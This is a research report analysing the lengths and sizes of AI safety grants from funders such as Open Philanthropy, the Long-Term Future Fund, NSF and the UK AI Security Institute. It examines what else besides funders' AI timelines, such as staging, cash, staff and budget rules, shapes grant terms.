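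Among the AI-related entries, the median grant without a term is about $890,000, compared with about $690,000 for those with a term. Three gifts to RAND, an American research organisation, total $13.5 million and make up more than half the money in grants without a term. Open Philanthropy let RAND's chief executive decide how to spend these gifts, so they may never have had a term to publish.

Grant records also differ in whether they list a term, even for similar projects. The sample includes six projects to build benchmarks for AI agents. The records list a two-year term for the projects at Cambridge and Jena but no term for the other four, including a New York University project that received $2.1 million, about four times as much as the Cambridge project. It seems unlikely that all four were much shorter than two years.

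The date of a recipient's next grant is not a reliable way to estimate a missing term, because a new grant can come before the old one ends. LISA received £563,600 without a stated term, apparently in July 2024, and its next grant came eight months later, in March 2025. The July grant's term may have been longer than eight months. An earlier LISA grant, for its coworking space, was for two years, and if it was the grant Open Philanthropy dates to November 2023, the July grant came only eight months into it.

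The 16 missing terms are probably shorter on average than the stated ones, though not in every case. The average for AI-related grants would fall from 2.1 years to 1.5 if all 16 were one year, and would stay at 2.1 if they were all two years. The true average is probably between 1.5 and 2.1 years, a wide range for a funder whose stated terms are nearly all the same.

### An average by grant or by dollar?

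Even with every term known, the average would depend on how much each grant counts. Suppose a funder makes ten one-year grants of $50,000 and two three-year grants of $2 million. If T is the term of a grant, A its amount and n the number of grants, the two obvious averages are

by count: ΣT ÷ n = (10 × 1 + 2 × 3) ÷ 12 ≈ 1.3 years

by dollar: ΣAT ÷ ΣA = ($0.5m × 1 + $4m × 3) ÷ $4.5m ≈ 2.8 years

Both averages are correct. The average across grants is closer to what a typical grantee experiences, while the dollar-weighted average shows how long the funder has committed a typical dollar. The median grant duration is one year, which does not reflect the large grants at all.

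A researcher who downloads only active awards will overestimate the usual term at the time of the award, because long grants stay on the list for longer. If the funder makes the same 12 grants every year, ten for one year and two for three years, then ten one-year grants and six three-year grants are active at any moment. Their average term is (10 × 1 + 6 × 3) ÷ 16 = 1.75 years.

In the coded sample, the 14 AI-related grants with a recorded term average 2.1 years, or 2.5 years when weighted by grant size. The difference is due to Open Philanthropy's grant of about $5.4 million over four years to Oxford for its AI governance programme. Without that grant, the unweighted average is 2.0 years and the weighted average is 1.9.

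A later grant would have an even larger effect. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, a third-party copy of the funder's record, lists $28.7 million over three years for the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI in September 2025, more than the other 14 grants combined. Adding it to the sample would raise the average by count to only 2.2 years, but the average by dollar to 2.8. A single grant could therefore make Coefficient's horizon appear longer. Reporting both averages and listing the largest grants separately would make this easy to see.

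### Missing and merged grants

Some grants never become public. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* gives reasons including grantees' safety in countries with hostile governments, requests for privacy, and the risk of helping political opponents. The last reason probably keeps more AI policy grants than laboratory research grants out of the public record, so the public sample may underrepresent policy work. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counts only public grants in its estimate of what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025, and its author did not know the total for unpublished grants.

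Some grants appear late, either because the grantee wants to announce them first or because the funder has a backlog. The newest year in any download therefore tends to show too few grants, and those grants are too recent to have been renewed. In 2023 Open Philanthropy stopped naming most individual grantees and removed some names from older pages. Without names, an outsider can't tell whether two grants for independent research went to the same person.

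A single entry can also contain several grants. The 68 entries in the sample cover at least 76 grants, because Open Philanthropy listed six hackathon prizes together and three other entries each combine two grants. One of those three lists "two grants totaling $580,236 over two years" to Good Ancestors, an Australian policy group. The two grants might have run side by side for two years, or one might have followed the other after a year. If they ran one after the other, neither was a multi-year award, and the later one may have been a renewal.

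Funding for a single purpose can also appear as several entries. Open Philanthropy made two simultaneous grants to help the Centre for Effective Altruism become independent, one to a British charity and one to its American sister organisation, and each has its own entry. Shared funding rounds could make this more common. According to *Closing the LTFF*, funders at Lightcone Commons who want to support the same project split the cost. If each funder publishes its own part, one award will look like several smaller ones.

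### Amounts and dates that change

Funders sometimes revise a grant after publishing it. Good Ventures, the foundation of Coefficient's main donors, lists a three-year grant of $2,160,000 in *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)*. The page gives an award date of April 2024 and includes a note that the amount changed in July 2025. It doesn't include the original amount, so a reader can't tell how much of the $720,000 a year was originally committed. If the change was an increase, it was a second funding decision, but a count of renewals would miss it because it has no separate record.

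Grant amounts can also be revised downward. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Alignment Research Projects (2024)* lists $2.4 million for research that Ethan Perez would mentor. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Alignment Research Projects (July 2024)* lists what appears to be the same grant at $680,000, with a note that the amount changed in September 2025. Two researchers who downloaded the data before and after the change could both copy it correctly and still report sizes that differ by a factor of 3.5.

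The dates of funded work also change, often without any new money. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for a 2020 summer camp for Cambridge students, but the pandemic made the camp impossible. The organisers planned to use that money in 2021, and the fund's next grant, originally for the 2021 camp, moved to 2022. EA Funds explains this in the write-up, but the amounts and purpose lines don't show it.

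No-cost extensions, which give grantees more time but no more money, are routine in academic research because hiring takes time and experiments run late. US universities can often extend a federal grant by up to a year. If a $600,000 grant lasts four years instead of three, its annualised size falls from $200,000 to $150,000. A database that replaces the old end date with the new one makes the funder appear to have committed to four years from the start. A database that keeps the old date records the commitment correctly but doesn't show how long the work lasted. Grants can also end early, as when a government cancels them.

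The original end date is better than a revised one for estimating implicit timelines, since it reflects what the funder was willing to promise when it made the grant. Researchers would have to save copies of the records regularly to be sure of having the original date.

### The same money twice

Some grantees are funders themselves. Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting* records $12 million that Open Philanthropy gave FAR.AI in June 2024 to regrant. Adding this award to FAR.AI's later grants would count up to $12 million twice. It would also mix grant lengths set by different funders. For example, Open Philanthropy could give FAR.AI two years to distribute the money, while FAR.AI could fund each researcher for six months. A total for the field should include only the final grants. A study of time horizons could use either Open Philanthropy's award or FAR.AI's grants, as long as it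 attributes each grant's length to the organisation that chose it.

The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund created a similar problem. Under the plan in *Closing the LTFF*, up to three quarters of its remaining money would be distributed mainly through Lightcone Commons, and the rest would pay for the Transformative AI Fund's first grants. The transfer to the new fund should not count as a grant with a term, because the money supports no research until the new fund grants it.

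Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy have also published the same grants on separate websites. A dataset that combines the two sites and treats them as different funders would count those grants twice.

Sites that combine records can add their own errors. Users of *EA Grants Database*, which collects data from the main effective-altruist funders, noticed that its smallest grants looked like software errors and that recent Coefficient grants were missing, and the developer fixed both problems. Longterm Wiki has a field for each grant's period, but in its *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2024)* (2026) that field is blank, although the description copied into the notes gives a term of two years. A program that reads only the period field would find no term for this grant.

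## How long do grants last at different kinds of funder?

Award records often omit how long a grant lasts, so calls for proposals, in which funders tell applicants how long their projects may run, are the fullest public source on grant length. The actual grants may be shorter or longer, and funders publish much less about them.

Funders' figures for grant length don't all mean the same thing. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for research on making machine-learning systems safe, sets maximum terms of three and four years. A British government scheme for research on AI's risks to society offered a fixed 12 months, according to C2D3's *Seed grant*, an advertisement on a University of Cambridge website. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives applicants an end date, September 2025. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance describes the funder's usual practice for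 first grants. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) gives an average for research grants across all fields. Maximums and averages are easy to confuse, but a programme with a maximum of three years might have an average of two.

In the table, advertised terms come from funding calls, and awarded terms come from grants funders have made. The two rows marked as yardsticks cover funding mostly or entirely for subjects other than AI safety.

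| Funder or programme | Year | Usual term | Usual size | Advertised or awarded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, technical AI safety call | 2025 | 6 months to 2 years for a single project | $50,000 to $5m | Advertised | Open Philanthropy |
| Open Philanthropy, AI governance call | Open in 2025 | 1 to 2 years for a first grant | $200,000 to $2m a year | Advertised | Open Philanthropy |
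| Open Philanthropy, AI-related grants with a stated term | Mostly 2024 to early 2025 | 2 years (11 of 14 grants) | About $690,000 (median) | Awarded | Open Philanthropy's grant descriptions |
| Long-Term Future Fund, grants to individuals | 2020 to 2024 | 6 months to 1 year | $10,000 to $150,000 at its successor | Awarded terms, advertised size | EA Funds; Zhang and colleagues |
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, smaller projects | 2023 | Up to 3 years | Up to $800,000 | Advertised | NSF |
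| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, larger projects | 2023 | Up to 4 years | $800,001 to $1.5m | Advertised | NSF |
| DARPA and NSF, AI Forge | 2026 | 1 year | About $1.5m | Advertised | DARPA |
| UK AI Security Institute, systemic safety seed grants | 2024 | 12 months | £200,000 | Advertised | C2D3 |
| UK AI Security Institute and partners, Alignment Project | 2025 | 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 if the institute pays directly | £50,000 to £1m | Advertised | UK AI Security Institute |
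| ARIA, one strand of Safeguarded AI | 2024 | Until September 2025 | About £220,000 to £350,000 for the first year (implied average) | Advertised | ARIA |
| Schmidt Sciences and partners, multi-agent safety call | 2026 | 1 to 2 years | Varies | Advertised | Cooperative AI Foundation |
| NSF, all research grants (yardstick) | Fiscal year 2025 | 3.0 years (mean) | $192,400 a year (mean) | Awarded, estimated | NSF |
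| HHMI Investigators (yardstick) | 2024 | 7 years | About $11m | Awarded | UMass Amherst |

### Effective-altruist funders

Open Philanthropy's range of six months to two years applies only to ordinary projects, one of the five kinds of grant in its technical call. It gave no term for the other four, which were research expenses, start-up money for new university laboratories, general support for existing research organisations, and funding to create new ones. The size range covers all five, so dividing $5 million by two years would combine the size of the largest grants with the term of ordinary projects. New laboratories and organisations usually need time to hire people before they produce much, so some of their grants may well have lasted longer than two years.

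The awards from this call are hard to check because Open Philanthropy was about to stop writing summary pages for most grants by the time it expected to decide. Applications closed in April 2025, and it hoped to decide on each within about two months of receiving it. Most of the 14 AI-related grants in the table came earlier, and they include a whole university programme as well as single projects, so we can't tell from them whether successful applicants to the call usually got the maximum.

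According to the governance call, Open Philanthropy typically prefers to start with a grant of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and to consider renewal once it has evidence of success. A first grant could therefore total $200,000 to $4 million. If a project does well early, Open Philanthropy may add money before the first grant ends.

In the governance call, Open Philanthropy gives the next 15 years as an example of how soon AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. In the technical call, it notes that many AI researchers and developers expect human-level AI within a decade. Neither figure is a median for transformative AI, but even a decade is long enough for five consecutive two-year grants, so expectations like these alone can't explain why the funder would limit grants to two years.

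The Long-Term Future Fund's grants to individuals were shorter and much smaller. Richard Ngo's grant was an exception. It was for three years because it paid for a PhD.

Some of the contrast with Open Philanthropy comes from a division of labour. In the governance call, Open Philanthropy says that other funders, such as the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, should ideally support projects that need less than $200,000 a year. Logan Smith's $80,000 a year is well below that threshold. If large funders routinely leave small requests to small funders, the small funders will pay most of the stipends for individuals, and their grants will look short even if everyone involved has the same timeline.

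The table has no rows for the Survival and Flourishing Fund or Manifund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund doesn't publish how long its grants last, and it gives nearly all its money as general support. An organisation can spend an unrestricted gift in six months or make it last two years, so the gift may not have a meaningful duration. Several donors can fund one project on Manifund, so even a known duration would be hard to attribute to any one donor's timeline.

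### Public agencies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave applicants to the Alignment Project differing guidance on how long projects should last. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, projects would last only four to six months, so applicants could not charge for equipment meant for long-term use. In answers to applicants' questions, AISI recommended four to six months only for projects it funded itself, and six to 24 months for the programme as a whole. When someone at a webinar asked about a "4-18 month" project, AISI answered without correcting the figure. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, AISI sets no standard length and promises a flexible approach that takes account of each project's duration.

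The size of the awards suggests that many projects run for longer than six months. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announces the first 60 recipients and a total of £27 million, an average of about £450,000 each. That would be £900,000 a year for a six-month project and £225,000 a year for a 24-month one. The lower figure is close to the £200,000 that the institute offered for its 12-month seed grants, and it seems more plausible for the recipients described, who include economists at Yale and MIT and physicists at Stanford. But the total may include computing as well as cash, and the announcement doesn't give the length of any project.

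University applicants foresaw problems with short projects. The UK AI Security Institute wanted work to start about two weeks after the parties signed the funding agreement, and one applicant pointed out that universities need time to recruit postdoctoral researchers. The institute replied that applicants could include recruitment in their timetable. It would pay PhD students for work on a project, but not for a full four-year degree.

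Another applicant asked how the selection board would weigh immediate results against longer-term, transformative ones, and the institute answered that it had no preference. This is consistent with giving short grants, because a short project can produce results long after it ends.

The institute also commits less than a 24-month grant term might suggest, because continued payment depends on the work going to plan. It pays monthly in arrears, after recipients report on milestones, and the funding agreement ends if the lead researcher moves to another university.

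AISI's earlier schemes were smaller. It received over 300 applications for its systemic safety seed grants and made 20 awards of up to £200,000 each. According to C2D3's advertisement, AISI and its partners planned larger awards in later rounds. AISI's *Grants* page lists £50,000 to £200,000 per project for the Challenge Fund but doesn't state how long the grants last.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is a clear example of staging, in which a funder supports long work through a series of short grants. For the strand in the table, ARIA expected to make 10 to 16 awards and spend up to £3.5 million in the first year, or roughly £220,000 to £350,000 per award. It would commit money only until September 2025, but planned to decide on a second phase six months earlier, in March. Someone who looked only at the first awards would see one short term and about 6% of the programme's £59 million.

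The Alignment Project's partners include the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the research organisation CIFAR. CIFAR advertised the British-led call to researchers with the same upper limit of £1 million, so Canadian money in the programme is awarded on the coalition's terms.

NSF's research grants are longer, lasting an estimated 3.0 years on average in fiscal year 2025. Their mean annualised size was $192,400, above the median of $154,200 because a few large awards raise the mean. NSF defines annualised size the same way this report does.

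The budget request for fiscal year 2027 would make NSF appear to plan further ahead while cutting its discretionary funding by 55%. The average research grant would last 3.2 years and be worth $218,800 a year, but the number of new research grants would fall from 5,800 to 2,100. The American Institute of Physics reports that Congress rejected a similar request the year before. If Congress accepted this one, an observer who looked only at average grant terms might think that NSF had come to expect transformative AI later.

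### Science philanthropies

Schmidt Sciences and other funders offer the same grant terms in two of the programmes in the table, the Alignment Project and the multi-agent safety call. Neither programme's grants last much longer than those in Open Philanthropy's technical call, so these programmes provide no evidence that a science philanthropy funds AI safety for longer than an effective-altruist funder does.

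HHMI gives much longer awards, but not for AI safety. It used to appoint its Investigators for five years at a time and later extended the term to seven. Applied to these terms, the formula from the simple model shows how misleading a change in grant length can be. If *a*, which measures how much more a longer project is worth, is 1.5, then

M = 5 × ln 2 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 6.9 years before the change

M = 7 × ln 2 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 9.7 years after it

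On this reading, HHMI's median estimate of the time until transformative AI had grown by almost three years. The same change would also make sense if the median had stayed at 10 years and HHMI's estimate of *a* had risen from 1.35 to 1.49. That would mean HHMI had decided that scientists do more valuable work when they have more time, which fits its own reason for long terms.

AI safety funders could make the same change. A funder that read new evidence in favour of long grants might lengthen its grants in the same year that its AI timeline became shorter. The two effects could cancel out, leaving grant length unchanged.

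### Open Philanthropy's money on NSF's terms

The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme makes it possible to separate a funder's beliefs from the rules of the institution that makes the grants. NSF ran the programme in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and planned to spend $20 million, half in fiscal year 2023 and half in 2024. Open Philanthropy gave $5 million, equal to a quarter of the planned budget.

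NSF offered two kinds of award. Foundation projects could cost up to $800,000 and last up to three years. Synergy projects could cost up to $1.5 million and last up to four years, and had to include experiments on a real learning system. For each deadline, NSF expected to fund up to five Foundation projects and four Synergy projects. At the maximum amounts, the cost would be

5 × $0.8m + 4 × $1.5m = $10m

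This exactly equals one year's budget, so NSF seems to have expected most projects to request close to the maximum amount. If projects also ran for the maximum time, the average term would be (5 × 3 + 4 × 4) ÷ 9 ≈ 3.4 years.

In a later announcement, NSF listed 11 university projects with a total of $10.9 million, or about $990,000 each, but did not give individual amounts or terms. Under NSF's limits, 11 Foundation projects could have received at most $8.8 million. Replacing a Foundation project with a Synergy project raises that maximum by $0.7 million, so at least three of the 11 must have been Synergy projects, which could last up to four years. A project of average size would receive about $330,000 a year over three years or $250,000 a year over four, both above NSF's mean for all research grants.

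Two years later, Open Philanthropy's own technical call offered single projects at most two years of funding. With *a* at 1.5, a two-year term implies a median timeline to transformative AI of 2.8 years, and a four-year term implies one of 5.5 years. The difference probably arose because NSF kept close to its normal terms, not because Open Philanthropy expected transformative AI later when it gave through NSF. NSF research grants in all fields last about three years on average.

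NSF judged proposals by its usual criteria, with some additions for this programme. It accepted applications only from US universities and nonprofit research organisations. Employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators.

Open Philanthropy may have had more influence on the subject of the research. The call covers ways to interpret the internal logic of learned models, and it lists systems that competently pursue unintended objectives among the possible failures. Both are central concerns of AI safety research. But several of the winning projects deal with robots, self-driving vehicles or electricity networks. A Harvard project on generative AI, which covers both near-term and long-term safety, is closer to the topics in Open Philanthropy's own call.

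One programme can't show that beliefs have no effect on grant length. Open Philanthropy's timeline may have shortened between the two calls, which would explain part of the difference. NSF's figures are also maximums, so some projects may have been shorter.

Open Philanthropy chose to join the programme, presumably knowing how long NSF's grants usually last. A funder that was almost certain transformative AI would arrive within two years would have had little reason to pay for four-year projects. In the simple model, a four-year project with no lag has a 76% chance of being in time if the funder's median is 10 years, and 40% if it is three. Joining is therefore weak evidence that Open Philanthropy did not have a very short timeline in 2023. Its decision to join is more informative than the length of the projects, which NSF limited.

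NSF grants don't always last three or four years. AI Forge, its 2026 programme with DARPA, offers each university about as much as the largest Synergy project received, but over as little as a quarter of the time. Per year, that is nearly eight times the size of NSF's average grant. The shorter term might be due to DARPA's influence or to three more years of AI progress, but this comparison can't separate the two.

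### Do the groups still differ when the recipients are alike?

Averages for whole groups depend heavily on who receives the money. Suppose two funders follow the same rule and give individuals six months and universities three years. The first makes nine in ten of its grants to individuals, and the second makes nine in ten to universities. Their average terms are

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.75 years

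0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.75 years

The second funder looks almost four times as patient as the first, although both would treat any given applicant the same way. A fair comparison has to separate grants to universities, nonprofits and individuals. Each of these comparisons is based on a handful of awards and calls.

Grants to **universities** vary in length as much within Open Philanthropy and within public agencies as between the two, so the type of funder does not predict which grants will be longer. Open Philanthropy funded benchmark projects at Cambridge and Jena for two years and the AI governance programme at Oxford for four. Among public agencies, NSF allowed up to four years in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems but offers only one in AI Forge. The Alignment Project recommends no more than two years.

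Grants of different lengths can provide similar amounts per year. The Cambridge project received a little over $500,000 for two years, or about $260,000 a year. An NSF Foundation project with the maximum budget and duration would receive about $267,000 a year for three years.

Nonprofits can get longer grants from Open Philanthropy, the effective-altruist funder, than from the Alignment Project. Open Philanthropy's 2024 and 2025 grants to FAR.AI each last three years. The Alignment Project, which also funds nonprofits such as LawZero, recommends at most two years for any project. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme was open to nonprofit research organisations and offered grants of three or four years, but universities led all 11 of the projects that NSF announced. The difference between Open Philanthropy and the Alignment Project may reflect the purpose of the money more than the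 type of funder. FAR.AI's grants support the organisation or a broad programme, while the Alignment Project pays for defined pieces of research.

Grants from AI companies could provide another comparison if their terms were public. Leading AI developers and philanthropies set up the AI Safety Fund, worth more than $10 million, in late 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names the recipients, including the universities of Toronto and Illinois and the nonprofit SecureBio, and gives their project titles, but it doesn't give the length of each grant.

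**Individuals** usually receive grants of six months to a year from the Long-Term Future Fund. NSF did not accept applications from individuals for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, so its longer terms are not evidence of how it would treat them. The Alignment Project accepts independent researchers, who can apply for the same six to 24 months as everyone else, and usually pairs them with an organisation that can manage the grant. Its range overlaps with the Long-Term Future Fund's, and the most visible difference is that its smallest grant, £50,000, is larger than the $40,000 that the Long-Term Future Fund paid Smith for six months.

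## What besides timelines makes a grant short or long?

A funder's caution, bank balance, staffing and legal rules all affect how long its grants last. Any of these can change the length even if the funder's view of AI stays the same.

### Waiting for evidence

In its AI governance call, Open Philanthropy prefers to start with one or two years of funding and renew after seeing results. The main benefit of staging grants this way is that the funder can stop. Economists call the value of keeping that choice open "option value."

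Suppose a new research group costs $1 million a year and wants four years of funding. There is a 40% chance that the group is good, in which case each year of its work is worth $2 million to the funder. Otherwise each year is worth only $0.5 million. The funder will find out which after two years. The expected value of a four-year grant, minus its cost, is

4 × (0.4 × $2m + 0.6 × $0.5m) − $4m = $0.4m

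If the funder instead gives two years and renews only if the group is good, the figure is

2 × $1.1m − $2m + 0.4 × (2 × $2m − 2 × $1m) = $1.0m

The option value is the difference, $0.6 million, which comes from the 60% chance of avoiding two more years of work that costs more than it is worth. The calculation doesn't depend on the date of transformative AI.

Short grants also have drawbacks, such as making it harder to hire. In this example, staging is still better unless the short term makes all the group's work at least 16% less valuable. But if the funder is already 95% sure that the group is good, the option value falls to $0.05 million, and a loss of less than 1% is enough to make the four-year grant better.

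A funder that stages its grants should therefore give short ones to newcomers and longer ones to groups it knows, whereas a short timeline is a reason to shorten both. Coefficient's largest awards only partly fit the staging pattern. Epoch AI's renewal was for three years, but Redwood Research, also a long-standing grantee, received two years of funding. In the governance call, Open Philanthropy also set a higher bar for general support than for single projects, and typically reserved it for organisations with a proven record.

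A funder that wants the option to stop funding a project needs either a short grant or a longer one with a condition. For example, grantmakers sometimes make the second half of a grant depend on agreed milestones. A four-year grant with such a condition has the same option value as two successive two-year grants, but its recorded term is twice as long as each of theirs. Open Philanthropy says that a renewal may be larger than the first grant, but the option to expand doesn't require a short first grant, because a funder can add money to a long grant at any time.

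Venture capital funds typically last about ten years, but they pay start-ups in rounds that often last only a year or two. In *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, Gompers (1995) examined a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies and found that investors checked on companies more often in industries with few physical assets, heavy research spending and high market values relative to book value. In those industries, founders can more easily keep spending on a failing project, and investors have less to sell if it fails. AI safety groups also do a lot of research and own little that anyone could sell, so a careful funder might keep their grants short whatever its timeline.

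The parallel is weaker when a funder stops funding a grantee. A good start-up that loses one investor can often find another. Coefficient provides most of the field's philanthropic money, so a group that it drops may have to close. Staging is therefore riskier for grantees than for start-ups, and a funder that cares about its grantees should stage less than an investor would.

Staging is a good explanation for Open Philanthropy's short first grants, since the funder gives this reason itself. It explains much less about grants to organisations that the funder has known for years. A funder may also stage its grants because it can't tell whether transformative AI is 3 or 30 years away and wants to learn more before it commits. Its short grants would then reflect uncertainty about timelines, and wouldn't necessarily mean that it expects transformative AI soon.

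### Money the funder doesn't have yet

Small funds often can't promise several years of support because they can't predict their income. In *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, Linch and calebp (August 2023) asked the public to support the Long-Term Future Fund, which they helped run. They thought the fund could usefully spend $1 million a month, but expected only about $720,000 from individual donors over the next six months.

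Open Philanthropy provided 40% of the fund's money in 2022. It later replaced its fixed grants with a temporary offer to add $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million over six months. The fund's planning horizon therefore depended partly on how far ahead Open Philanthropy would commit money.

Two weeks after the appeal, the fund had about $3.3 million, including the matching money. At Logan Smith's rate of $80,000 a year, this would pay 82 people for six months or 13 people for three years. A fund that chose three-year grants would have to turn away most of its good applicants and would have no money left for later applicants.

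The appeal led to an unusually explicit discussion of how much a delay costs. A donor asked how urgent the need was, and calebp guessed that $100 now was as useful to the fund as $140 in three months. The fund had many good applications and little money, and it expected larger donations later in the year. Expressed as the yearly discount rate δ from the simple model, the guess is

δ = ln 1.4 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 1.35

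Someone who mistook this impatience for a forecast about AI would calculate a median time to transformative AI of ln 2 ÷ 1.35, or about half a year, and conclude that the fund expected it by early 2024.

Another donor found the guess implausible. If money really was so much scarcer now, the donor asked, why not pay each researcher half now and the rest in three months, when the large donors had arrived? On calebp's figures, half of each grant would then cost the fund 1/1.4 as much, so its money would go further by a factor of

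1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 1.4) ≈ 1.17

The donor described the choice as funding 14 researchers on short grants or 10 with all their money up front. That overstates the gain from short grants, because only half of each payment would be delayed. Realistically, short grants would fund fewer than 12 researchers, compared with 10 paid up front.

One of the fund's managers replied that even 12-month grants were hard on independent researchers. With three-month grants, many would spend much of their time looking for other jobs, and some would leave for universities or companies. Project leaders would struggle to hire anyone, and the fund might be unable to pay a graduate student for part of a semester. The fund was also only hoping to receive the later money. It could borrow against a donor's firm written promise, but it couldn't plan around donations nobody had yet offered.

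The manager's reply shows why a cash shortage shortens grants only up to a point. Research and employment both need some minimum period of support, and the fund would rather make fewer grants than go below that minimum.

Larger organisations have made similar cuts. The Centre for Effective Altruism briefly allowed two-year renewals in its programme for local community organisers, then dropped them because its funding was uncertain.

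Lack of cash only partly explains the Long-Term Future Fund's short grants, because the fund was already giving researchers one-year grants in November 2020, long before this shortage. It explains Coefficient's two-year terms even less well, because Coefficient has far more money.

### Security or flexibility?

Funders with plenty of money might still disagree about whether grants should be longer. One researcher in the effective altruism movement proposed grants of two to five years for people with strong records, some of whom reapplied every year although no funder had ever turned them down. Longer grants would save funders and grantees paperwork and make careers more secure, which matters more to people as they get older or have children. The researcher thought this security might cost less than higher pay, since reliable grantees would probably return any money they didn't need.

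The main objection to long grants was that they tie up money. A funder that promises an experienced person $300,000 over three years can't use the second and third years' money for a better newcomer. The same critic added that donors expect small funds to spend their donations within about a year and complain if they don't. Donors also change which causes they support, so a fund that makes long promises may be relying on donors who will no longer support it.

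The same critic argued that workplaces with great job security, such as governments and universities, tend to be less productive. This was the weakest part of the case, because the critic gave no data and such workplaces differ from start-ups in many other ways. Another participant cited research that linked job insecurity to lower productivity and worse health.

Short grants also affect who applies. People with families or mortgages may choose a steady job instead, and a funder that compares only its applicants won't notice their absence. One participant had left grant-funded work largely for that reason.

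The length of a grant is a poor measure of a researcher's job security. Funders can take months to decide, so a researcher on a one-year grant may have to apply for the next one with only six months of work to show. An ordinary job in the United States may offer only two weeks' notice, yet many people would prefer it to a one-year contract because the job continues by default.

Some participants therefore suggested changing how grants end. A funder could pay month by month and continue unless it gave notice, or follow a $1 million grant with an automatic $200,000 the next year so that a group had time to wind down. A monthly grant might support someone for years, but its committed term would be one month. With *a* at 1.5, the simple model's formula would then give a median timeline of six weeks.

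Most of these arguments would apply equally if transformative AI were a century away. Two funders with the same timeline could weigh them all and reasonably choose different grant terms.

### What applicants ask for

Some grants are short because the applicant didn't request a longer one. Funders often approve the period in the application, and an organisation may believe that a one-year plan with quick growth looks more convincing than a slow plan. Suppose a small group could request either $300,000 over three years or $200,000 for one year. If it requests the second and the funder approves it, the applicant's choice has made the grant a third as long and doubled its annualised size.

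Evidence on how common this is comes mostly from people's impressions. Someone with experience of charity start-ups reported seeing no push towards early growth, only pressure in the opposite direction. Grantmakers can also lengthen or shorten the grant period before they approve a grant. Comparing the terms applicants requested with the terms they received would show how much grantmakers change them, but funders rarely publish the requests.

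Some public funders are giving applicants more choice over how long their awards last. In August 2026, NSF announced calls worth over $1.5 billion that offer researchers more flexible award periods. The lengths of those awards will depend more on what researchers want, so they will be a poorer guide to the agency's own plans.

### Too few grantmakers

Longer grants save staff time. To keep 150 people funded, a funder has to make 300 decisions a year if its grants last six months, but only 75 if they last two years. A funder with plenty of money and few staff has a reason to lengthen its grants even if it expects transformative AI soon.

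Several AI safety funders seem to be in this position. A former Coefficient grantmaker roughly estimated in March 2026 that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. They directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and the grantmaker expected more than $1 billion in 2026. If a funder triples its budget for new awards without hiring anyone or making more decisions, each decision has to commit three times as much money. The funder could triple the annualised size of its grants, or keep the size the same and extend a two-year term to six years.

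A funder could also leave some of the money unspent. The former grantmaker saw promising proposals wait too long or fail because nobody had time to assess them. Coefficient also paused its AI governance call, partly so that staff could spend more time looking for projects themselves. These responses reduce the number of grants but needn't make any of them longer.

A lack of staff did not lead the Long-Term Future Fund to make long grants either. Its parent organisation, EA Funds, had only one full-time employee in 2023, as Linch and calebp explain, and relied on part-time fund managers. EA Funds had made more than 300 grants of under $300,000 the year before. The fund was also short of money, which seems to have influenced the terms of its grants more than the lack of staff did.

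Staffing plausibly affects grant length, but there is less direct evidence for this than for the effects of staging or lack of cash. Having too few staff can offset the shortening effect of short timelines, so an overworked funder that expects short timelines may make the same three-year grants as a well-staffed funder that expects longer ones.

### Public budget rules

Congress normally decides US agencies' budgets one year at a time, while research projects last longer. NSF's *Proposal & Award Policies & Procedures Guide (PAPPG)* (2024) describes two kinds of grant. With a standard grant, NSF commits a set level of support for the whole period and doesn't say whether it will fund more. With a continuing grant, it commits support for an initial period, usually a year, and says it intends to fund further periods if money is available and the results are good enough.

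A three-year continuing grant could count as a commitment of one year or three, but three is closer to what NSF intends. Under the award rules in NSF's *Chapter VI*, the later payments get high priority and normally don't compete with new proposals. NSF may reduce them if budgets change, but it says reductions are rare without major unexpected constraints. Counting only the first payment would therefore make NSF's time horizon look much shorter than it is.

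Budget law also limits how long a grant can last. Most NSF money becomes unusable five years after the last date on which the agency could commit it. If that date is 30 September 2026, researchers have until 30 September 2031 to spend the money, and extending the grant doesn't move the deadline. NSF therefore could not promise ten years of support from a single year's budget of this kind, however far off it expected transformative AI to be.

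#### Paying for all the years at once

Since 2025, US science agencies have paid for more of their multi-year awards in full at the start, which officials call forward funding. According to Briefly's summary of an analysis by *Science*, NSF cut the number of new continuing grants from 2,600 to 1,100 in fiscal year 2025 and paid some existing ones ahead of schedule. An anonymous employee described the fall in new grants as one of several changes meant to reduce NSF's future obligations in case President Trump's proposed budget cut went through.

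NSF and the Long-Term Future Fund responded to uncertain income in opposite ways. The Long-Term Future Fund could save its money, so it kept its commitments short. NSF can lose money it doesn't commit in time, so it has a reason to fund later years of a grant up front.

To see how a switch to upfront payment affects the data, suppose an agency has $90 million a year and makes three-year grants of $1 million a year each. If it pays in yearly instalments, it can start 30 grants a year while paying for 60 older ones. It then starts paying for new grants in full upfront, but keeps paying the older ones year by year.

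| Year | Owed to older grants | New grants | Amount committed at the start of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | $60m | 30 | $1m |
| First year after | $60m | 10 | $3m |
| Second year after | $30m | 20 | $3m |
| Third year and later | None | 30 | $3m |

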